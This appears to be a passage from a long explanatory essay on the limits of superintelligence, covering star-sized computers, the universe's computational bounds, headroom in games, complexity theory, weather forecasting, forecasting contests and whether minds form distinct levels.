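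Sandberg also suggests a less drastic solution. In people, fast low-level systems handle most of perception and movement, and people often credit their conscious mind with things those systems did several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them. People still feel like a single person even after surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of their brain. A larger mind could have many more levels, with the highest ones working very slowly and the lower ones dealing with anything urgent. Sandberg's later post makes the same point about civilisations. The universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to the civilisation as a whole but seem frozen to its individual members.

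A mind can tolerate some delay, but the delays in a brain are at most about ten times as long as one step of a neuron. In a star-sized machine with parts that take a nanosecond per step, the delays would be a trillion times as long as one step. Before a signal from one region reached the rest, that region could form plans, revise them and perhaps redesign itself. The highest level might still feel unified, as the head of a large company may feel in charge, but it would have little control over the regions.

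The choice between the two designs also depends on the problem. Bradbury conceded that a Jupiter brain might be quicker for a limited set of problems, but thought a Matrioshka brain better for the largest ones. If every step of a calculation needs a result from the far side of the machine, a Jupiter-sized brain can complete about 180,000 steps a day, while a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun can complete only 87. If the work divides into independent pieces, the sphere can do far more of it, because a Jupiter-sized body that radiates its heat at 1,000 kelvin can use only about a hundred-thousandth of the Sun's output.

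In a reply below the same post, its author describes a Jupiter brain as a home for software minds, which could be one gigantic intellect or a society living in virtual realities. Under Bostrom's classification, a star-sized machine would most naturally be a collective superintelligence, though its members could themselves be fast or brilliant minds. His 1998 definition excluded companies because they are not intellects, and it might exclude a Matrioshka brain for the same reason, regardless of its computing power.

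### The universe as a computer

Lloyd's 2001 paper *Computational capacity of the universe* extended his calculation for the ultimate laptop to everything whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang. The new calculation has three steps, and Lloyd ignored factors of less than about ten.

1. The universe contains about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms of matter per cubic metre. If its age is t, the region has a volume of roughly (ct)³, so the energy of its matter is ρc² × (ct)³, where ρ is the density.
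2. By Margolus and Levitin's theorem, dividing this energy by ħ gives the greatest number of changes of state per second.
3. Multiplying by the age of the universe gives the total so far:

ρc⁵t⁴ / ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

The universe could store at most about 10⁹⁰ bits, and only if all its matter turned into radiation. Gravity might raise this limit to 10¹²⁰ bits, but nobody can be sure without a quantum theory of gravity.

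No computer in the universe could have done more than this by now, even if it had used all the matter in it. Lloyd adds that a quantum computer would need at least that many operations and bits to simulate the universe accurately. By comparison, he estimated that all human-made computers had performed at most about 10³¹ operations in the previous two years.

Whether the universe has been computing depends partly on how "computing" is defined. Nearly all of the 10¹²⁰ changes are particles moving and interacting, so at most the universe has been computing its own future. The limit also counts changes to fully distinguishable states, so Jordan's later proof implies that it is not a strict limit on logical steps.

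### Waiting for a colder universe

Empty space is now at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands, so erasing a bit will take less energy for any machine that can release its heat into space. Dyson argued that life in a universe that cooled forever could think an unlimited number of thoughts with a limited supply of energy, by thinking more and more slowly. But Sandberg points out that a mind with a fixed number of bits has a finite number of possible states, so if it lives forever it must eventually repeat itself.

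The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and physicists expect this to keep its temperature from falling below about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. That rules out an unlimited number of bit erasures, but at that temperature each one would take 10³⁰ times less energy than it does today.

A Dyson sphere should glow in the infrared, but a survey of 384 nearby Sun-like stars found no good candidates. Another search found four, but Wright reports that they were probably distant red giants. To explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2016 that such civilisations might be "aestivating", as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. They would gather resources early and then wait for the universe to cool, when the same energy would support 10³⁰ times as much computing.

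In 2019, Charles Bennett, the pioneer of reversible computing, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied that the aestivation hypothesis assumes a computer can get rid of its entropy only by heating up empty space. A computer can also transfer entropy to anything that is not yet completely disordered. For example, it can move an unwanted bit into blank memory, which uses up one blank bit whether the temperature is 300 kelvin or nearly zero. The universe today is full of matter that could serve the same purpose, so a civilisation can start computing now without losing the benefit expected from waiting.

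The reply removes the main reason for a civilisation to stay completely inactive. Temperature may still matter in the very distant future, once only space itself is left to absorb entropy. Until then, a civilisation that stays inactive while its stars burn wastes much of the order it could have used.

### From a brain to the universe

The figures below count different things, so only those in the same unit can be compared. For example, the figure for the ultimate laptop counts every change of state, including those that erase nothing, while the figure for the coldest Dyson sphere counts only erased bits. The laptop's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it would outperform the sphere.

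| System | Amount | What it counts | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 10¹⁵ per second | floating-point operations | Carlsmith's central estimate |
| All AI chips, July 2026 | 4 × 10²² per second | floating-point operations | 16-bit numbers, peak speed |
| All living people | 8 × 10²⁴ per second | floating-point operations | 10¹⁵ for each brain |
| H100s powered by the whole Sun | 5 × 10³⁸ per second | floating-point operations | 700 watts per chip |
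| Bradbury's Matrioshka brain | 6 × 10³⁹ to 6 × 10⁴⁰ per second | floating-point operations | 10¹⁵ for each brain, population of 1999 |
| Jupiter brain 100,000 km across | 10⁴⁹ per second | instructions | almost no bit erasures |
| Computer with a brain's 20 watts | 7 × 10²¹ per second | bit erasures | Landauer limit at room temperature |
| Dyson sphere at 300 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ per second | bit erasures | Landauer limit |
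| Coldest possible Dyson sphere | 10⁴⁹ per second | bit erasures | unlimited material |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ per second | changes of state | one bit per atomic nucleus |
| Ultimate laptop, one kilogram | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ per second | changes of state | all its mass turned into energy |
| The universe, on average | 10¹⁰² per second | changes of state | all matter within range of light |
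| The universe, since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ in total | changes of state | all matter within range of light |

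## How much ability more computation can buy

The Sun's output could power about 10⁴⁷ bit erasures a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second. The first number is 10³² times the second, but bit erasures and floating-point operations are different units. Counting floating-point operations for both gives a ratio of about 2 × 10²⁸. On either figure, a computer using all of the Sun's output would have vastly more computing power than a brain, but we can't infer from either ratio how much more intelligent it would be.

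For many tasks, the question of how much extra computation would help has no clear meaning, since nobody can say what it would be to write a novel 10³² times as well. Where people can measure results, extra computation sometimes improves them enormously and sometimes not at all. The improvement depends on how far the best human performance is from the best possible, and on how fast the computation required grows as the task gets harder.

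### Games

In tic-tac-toe, more computation cannot improve on the best human play, and in checkers it could add very little. Marion Tinsley, the best human checkers player, lost fewer than ten games in about 40 years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that neither side can force a win. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the team's computers had to examine only about 10¹⁴ of them for the proof. A program that follows the proof never loses, and a computer the size of a solar system could do no better against an opponent who makes no mistakes. The larger computer might still win more often against people, by choosing the drawn positions in which they are most likely to make a mistake.

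Chess leaves far more room to improve on human play. Strength is measured in Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 higher than an opponent should score about ten times as many points. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, in 2014, and the best engines are rated around 3650 on lists compiled from games between computers. The two scales don't match exactly, but with a gap of that size Carlsen would draw about one game in 40 and win none. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that Carlsen isn't any good at chess by the standards of computers, and that he seems good because we compare him with other people, who evolved to do other things.

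In the 1980s and 1990s, doubling a chess computer's speed added roughly 50 to 70 points to its rating. At that rate, a factor of 10³², or about 106 doublings, would add more than 5,000 points, but most estimates put the rating of perfect play between 3,600 and a little over 4,000. Today's best engines gain much less from each doubling, perhaps 20 or 30 points in slow games. They also draw with each other so often that tournament organisers make them start from positions that favour one side.

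A star-powered computer could probably work out the best move in every chess position, after which more computation could not improve its play. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions. At 10⁴⁷ operations a second, the computer could spend a million operations on each and finish in under an hour and a half, ignoring the time needed to move data. Storing the results at one bit per atomic nucleus would take about 10²⁰ kilograms of matter, a tenth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres.

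Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions, more than the 10¹²⁰ changes of state that Lloyd estimates the whole universe could have made since the Big Bang. Even a proof that examined only the square root of the number of positions would take the star-powered computer about 10³⁰ years. But a game can be this hard to solve without leaving much room for better play. Professionals used to guess that a perfect player could give them a head start of three or four stones and still win. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, and won. If the professionals guessed right, programs had by then closed about half the gap between the best humans and perfect play.

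*Intermediate Superintelligence* suggests that computers' advantage over people shrinks as tasks become more open-ended. Computers beat people at multiplication by an astronomical factor and at chess by a large one, but when the essay came out they could not compete with a capable programmer or novelist. It offers two explanations: AI was still at an early stage, or complex problems run into a combinatorial explosion that leaves little room to improve on the best humans. The first explanation now looks better for programming. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI converted a 500,000-line codebase between programming languages in under two weeks.

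### Problems that double with every variable

The satisfiability problem is to determine whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true by some combination of their values. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, points out that trying all 2ⁿ combinations always finds the answer. Many practical problems, such as drawing up a timetable or checking a chip design for faults, can be translated into this form.

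Because each extra variable doubles the work, a machine with 10³² times the computing power can handle only this many more variables in the same time:

log₂ 10³² ≈ 106

The comparison is quite different for methods whose work grows more slowly. Suppose a computer with a brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second works on one problem for a year, and a machine 10³² times as powerful does the same.

| Steps needed for size n | Example | Largest size, brain-scale computer | Largest size, 10³² times the power |
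|---|---|---|---|
| n² | comparing every pair in a list | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| n³ | multiplying matrices by the school method | 3 × 10⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1.307ⁿ | satisfiability with short clauses, best usable method | about 190 | about 470 |
| 2ⁿ | trying every combination | about 75 | about 181 |
| n! | trying every order in which to visit n cities | 23 | 44 |

A quantum computer could search the combinations in about 2^(n/2) steps, using a method that Lov Grover published in 1996. That would double the sizes in the 2ⁿ row. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum computer can do substantially better if it can only test combinations, so a larger improvement has to come from using the structure of the problem.

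The 1.307ⁿ row is for 3-SAT, the version of the problem in which no clause has more than three variables. A few researchers took several decades to find a method this good. With it, a brain-scale computer can solve slightly larger 3-SAT problems than a star-powered computer that tries every combination, even though the star-powered computer is 32 orders of magnitude more powerful.

### The algorithms of autumn 2026

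Until October 2026, every known method for solving 3-SAT took a number of steps that grew as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is a constant. Most computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that no method can bring c below some fixed value above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved it that month. In Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the exponent still rises with n, but so slowly that the exponent divided by n approaches zero. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input, after writing about 14 million tokens. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively, published an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

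None of this helps anyone solve a real problem. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026) calculates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* when Anthropic's method would overtake the best existing ones. After several improvements, the most favourable case he considers requires about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, or 10¹²⁶, while the universe can store at most 10¹²⁰ bits on the most generous estimate. He also proves that no amount of tuning can make an algorithm built on the same grid-like plan useful for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

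An older and weaker limit may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a conjecture from 1990, which implies that no method can solve 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The paper shows that many results that relied on the exponential time hypothesis also follow from this conjecture, with slightly smaller exponents. It is also unknown whether any method can substantially beat exhaustive search when there is no limit on the length or number of clauses.

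The gains were just as small in practice for a much easier problem. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduces it to 1.9992. If both methods had the same constant factors, the new one would save less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for it to save half.

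How the result came about is better evidence of headroom than the exponent is. Claude found the algorithm by changing an old method for multiplying matrices so that it skips the work needed only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas, starting from different formulas, and failed. Researchers had shown that many other problems were at least as hard as 3SUM or a related problem about shortest paths. They did this by translating one problem into another, so that a fast way to solve the second could also be used to solve the first. One new algorithm therefore improved the known methods for many problems at once.

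Theorists have had less success at proving that a method is the best possible, but two proofs from November did so. One concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. The usual method takes about n log n operations for n samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can work with fewer. The proof covers linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds the results.

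For a billion samples, log₂ n is about 30, and its square root is about 5.5. If the hidden constants were similar, no intelligence could improve on the 1965 method by more than a factor of about 5.5 with a circuit of this kind. For a signal of 10⁹⁰ bits, the factor would be only 17.

The other proof concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computing in today's AI. The school method takes n³ steps for matrices with n rows. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that many experts were extremely confident the exponent could fall to almost 2. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. A machine with 10³² times the computing power could thus multiply matrices with at most about 10¹⁴ times as many rows, compared with 10¹⁶ if the exponent were 2.

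Matrix multiplication can be sped up less than experts hoped, but multiplying two n-digit numbers can be sped up more than they thought. The previous best method for multiplying such numbers took about n log n steps. Harvey (2026) says in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most people believed this was optimal, until OpenAI's model found a slightly faster method. Claims that people are already close to the best possible performance at something should therefore be treated with caution unless there is a proof.

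### Does hardness protect us from a superintelligence?

In April 2026, before any of these results, Adams argued that computational hardness limits every mind. Finding the shortest route through many cities, or the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag, belongs to a class of problems called NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one in every case. Adams expects hard problems to constrain a superintelligence just as they constrain people, and suggests deliberately using them to build barriers, as cryptographers do.

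The autumn results weaken his confidence in complexity theory a little. He relies on the unproved hypothesis that NP-complete problems have no efficient method (P ≠ NP), and some of the hypotheses that were disproved had looked almost as secure. But the new 3-SAT algorithms are useless for any problem small enough to fit in the universe, and in November OpenAI and Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of his assumption. It implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate certain quantities, whoever or whatever designs it.

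A bigger problem for Adams is that hard problems often leave little room for improvement in practice. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds the shortest route through any set of points, but in 2006 a team led by William Cook found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest. Simple methods get within a few per cent of the shortest route on much larger maps. If a delivery company's routes are already only 2% longer than the shortest possible ones, a superintelligence could save it at most 2% of the distance, and a superintelligence that couldn't find the shortest routes would hardly be at a disadvantage. Hardness is an obstacle only to someone who needs an exact answer to a difficult case, as a codebreaker does.

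Better methods have also reduced the computation AI needs to reach a given level of performance, by about a factor of three a year according to an estimate by Genewein and colleagues. After ten years at that rate, the same performance would take 59,000 times less computation. That gain is larger than the factor of 35,000 between today's transistors and the Landauer limit. Nobody has proved how long this trend can continue.

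### Two weeks of weather

Weather forecasts have a different kind of limit because the atmosphere is chaotic. Small measurement errors grow until the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. If errors always doubled every two days, measuring 10³² times as precisely would lengthen a forecast by about 212 days (106 doublings of two days each). In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the gain could be much smaller, because small features of the weather change faster than large ones.

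Suppose you halve the size of the smallest feature you can measure, and this makes forecasts useful for one more day. In a standard theory of turbulence, features half as large change about 1.6 times as fast, so halving the size again adds only 0.63 days, and the next halving adds 0.40:

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … ≈ 2.7 days

However many times you repeat this, you never gain more than 2.7 days. A superintelligence with a sensor in every cubic millimetre of air would face the same limit on forecasting. Meteorologists usually put that limit at about two weeks for everyday weather, and today's forecasts are useful for about ten days.

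The two-week figure is less certain than it used to be. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used an AI weather model to work backwards from what happened and find small changes to the starting conditions that would have produced a better forecast. With those changes, the model had some skill beyond 30 days. This suggests that the limit isn't as well established as a theorem, but it doesn't show that month-long forecasts are possible, because nobody could have known the right changes in advance and AI models may smooth over the small disturbances that Lorenz was worried about.

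Forecasts can still improve before they reach that limit. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). The extra day can give a city time to evacuate. The gain came from training on decades of past weather, not from doing more computation for each forecast. AI weather models typically run in minutes on a few chips, while conventional ones take hours on a supercomputer. If the limit is real, though, forecasts can't improve by many more days.

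### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that computers can far outperform people at calculation and games such as chess, but argue that few important tasks are like that. They think many human tasks are more like weather forecasting. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at predicting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

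A little algebra shows why forecasting might have so little headroom. Suppose an event has a true probability p, and a forecaster gives it a probability q. A common way of scoring forecasts takes the squared difference between q and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and lower is better. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21. Someone who says 60% scores 0.22. Unlimited intelligence would reduce that person's score by less than 5%, because nearly all of it comes from chance.

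The best estimate of an event's probability depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone watching a coin toss from across the room would give heads a 50% chance, but a machine that measured the coin's speed and spin could often predict the result. Similarly, a superintelligence that read every local newspaper and tracked every ship might be less uncertain about a war than any human team. It could also make events much easier to predict by influencing them.

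Metaculus, a forecasting website, provides the best test so far. In September 2026 AI systems took the first two places in its Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because one contest involves a good deal of luck and most of the human entrants were not professionals.

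Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which is much closer to what they had in mind. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap was about as small in the spring of 2026, but a year earlier it had been 20 points. The bots caught up with the professionals in about a year but did not pull ahead over the next few months.

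That is what one would expect if people were already near the limit of forecasting accuracy. If there had been much room to improve and the bots had kept improving at the earlier rate, they would have led by several points in the summer. Two rounds are too few to rule out such a lead in the next one, and the bots may have matched people because they rely on the same news reports and human forecasts. The prediction has held so far, but it should start to look doubtful if the bots lead by a clear margin for a year or two.

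The evidence on persuasion is more mixed. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into a particular answer. The model succeeded more often, even when the answer was wrong and agreeing cost people money. This counts slightly against Narayanan and Kapoor, although the human persuaders were ordinary people earning a bonus, not trained salespeople. The participants also had only small sums to lose, which made them much easier to persuade than people risking their savings would be.

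Language models have a similar limit in their basic task of predicting the next piece of text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how the prediction error falls as models and their training data grow. By their formula, the error of their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla was about 1.94, and a model with unlimited size and data would still have an error of 1.69, so more computation could reduce the error by at most 13%.

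Such a model's ability could improve by more than 13%. Most words in a text are either easy or impossible to predict, but the few others include those in the last line of a difficult proof. A model that improved only by getting those right would be a far better mathematician, though its average error would hardly fall.

### Neither all-knowing nor all-powerful

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that apply to any superintelligence. They add that we can rarely tell from these limits whether it could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of the eighteenth century.

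| Limit | What it rules out | Why it doesn't settle whether ageing is curable |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | signals faster than light, or bit erasures below the Landauer limit | no known law requires bodies to age, and some animals, such as hydras, barely seem to |
| Real time | seeing in a week what a drug does over 20 years, unless a simulation is accurate enough | early chemical signs of ageing might replace some long trials |
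| Manipulating matter | making any arrangement of atoms, or making one instantly | cells already repair and rebuild tissue |
| Observation and control | knowing the exact state of every molecule in a body | doctors cure infections without knowing it |
| Complexity | a fast, exact method for every case of the hardest problems, if P ≠ NP | the cases that occur in biology may be easier |
| Logic | a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop | designing a treatment doesn't require one |

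The limit in the last row is the firmest of the six, because Alan Turing proved it in 1936. Suppose a program H could always determine whether another program would stop. You could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist. This argument holds however much computing power is available.

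A good method can sometimes answer questions that brute force can't, even about whether a program ever stops. One Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that follows a table of rules, has only six states but runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). No physical machine could run it to the end, but people found a pattern in what it does and used it to prove that it stops. Turing proved that no single method can tell whether every program stops, but his theorem leaves open how many programs a clever enough mind could understand.

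Protein folding shows how a complexity limit can mislead people about what AI can do. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 largely worked out the shapes of proteins, even though finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain of amino acids is NP-complete in simplified models. Biologists rarely meet the hard cases because natural proteins evolved to fold reliably by themselves, often in less than a second.

The limits still mean that a superintelligence couldn't do everything. It couldn't forecast the weather for a particular afternoon ten years ahead, or get a reply from a star 100 light years away in less than 200 years. But people usually argue about less extreme feats, such as developing a vaccine or a cheap fusion reactor. For those, asking an engineer which step would take longest is more useful than a general theorem.

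### Levels or a continuum

Some writers imagine that minds above ours would form distinct levels. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981), the American military builds a supercomputer, Golem, to plan wars, but Golem loses interest in them and lectures to scientists instead. It describes intelligence as a series of levels separated by "zones of silence". To rise a level, a mind must rebuild itself without being able to foresee the result, and it may not survive. Another computer in the story, Honest Annie, has already gone further than Golem and no longer speaks to people.

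Orion's Arm, a science-fiction setting that volunteers have been developing online since 2000, turns this idea into a ranking. It has six "singularity" levels above ordinary humans, and minds at the highest level run on computers larger than planets. Minds at each level are supposed to be incomprehensible to those below. The setting's writers chose the number six, which doesn't follow from anything in physics or computer science.

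Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum without such levels, although they think progress on particular tasks may be uneven. The results for exponential search fit a continuum, because every doubling of computing power lets the search handle one more variable.

Smooth improvement can look like a sudden leap. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A machine that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. An observer who saw only the finished work might conclude that the machine had reached a new level, when its accuracy on each step had risen by less than five percentage points. For a task with 10,000 steps, the same leap would come at a higher accuracy per step, so the machine would appear to reach a new level at different points on different tasks.

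Lem's idea is more plausible as a claim about how minds change. The human retina has its wiring in front of the light-sensitive cells, which leaves a blind spot in each eye. Octopus eyes don't have this fault, but evolution can't turn our design into theirs through small steps that are each an improvement. A mind that improved itself only through small, safe changes could get stuck in the same way, and might need a risky redesign to go further. The barrier would then depend on the mind's starting design, so some minds might never meet it.

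In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, replaced most of its hand-written rules for judging positions with a small neural network. Its rating rose by about 100 points, much more than any single change had added in years of adjusting the old rules. But the old version could have come close to the same rating with several times as much computing power.

If ability came in real levels, many unrelated abilities would appear at about the same amount of computing power, even in machines of different designs. In the language models built so far, abilities have mostly appeared one at a time, and some, like counting objects in a picture, still lag behind.
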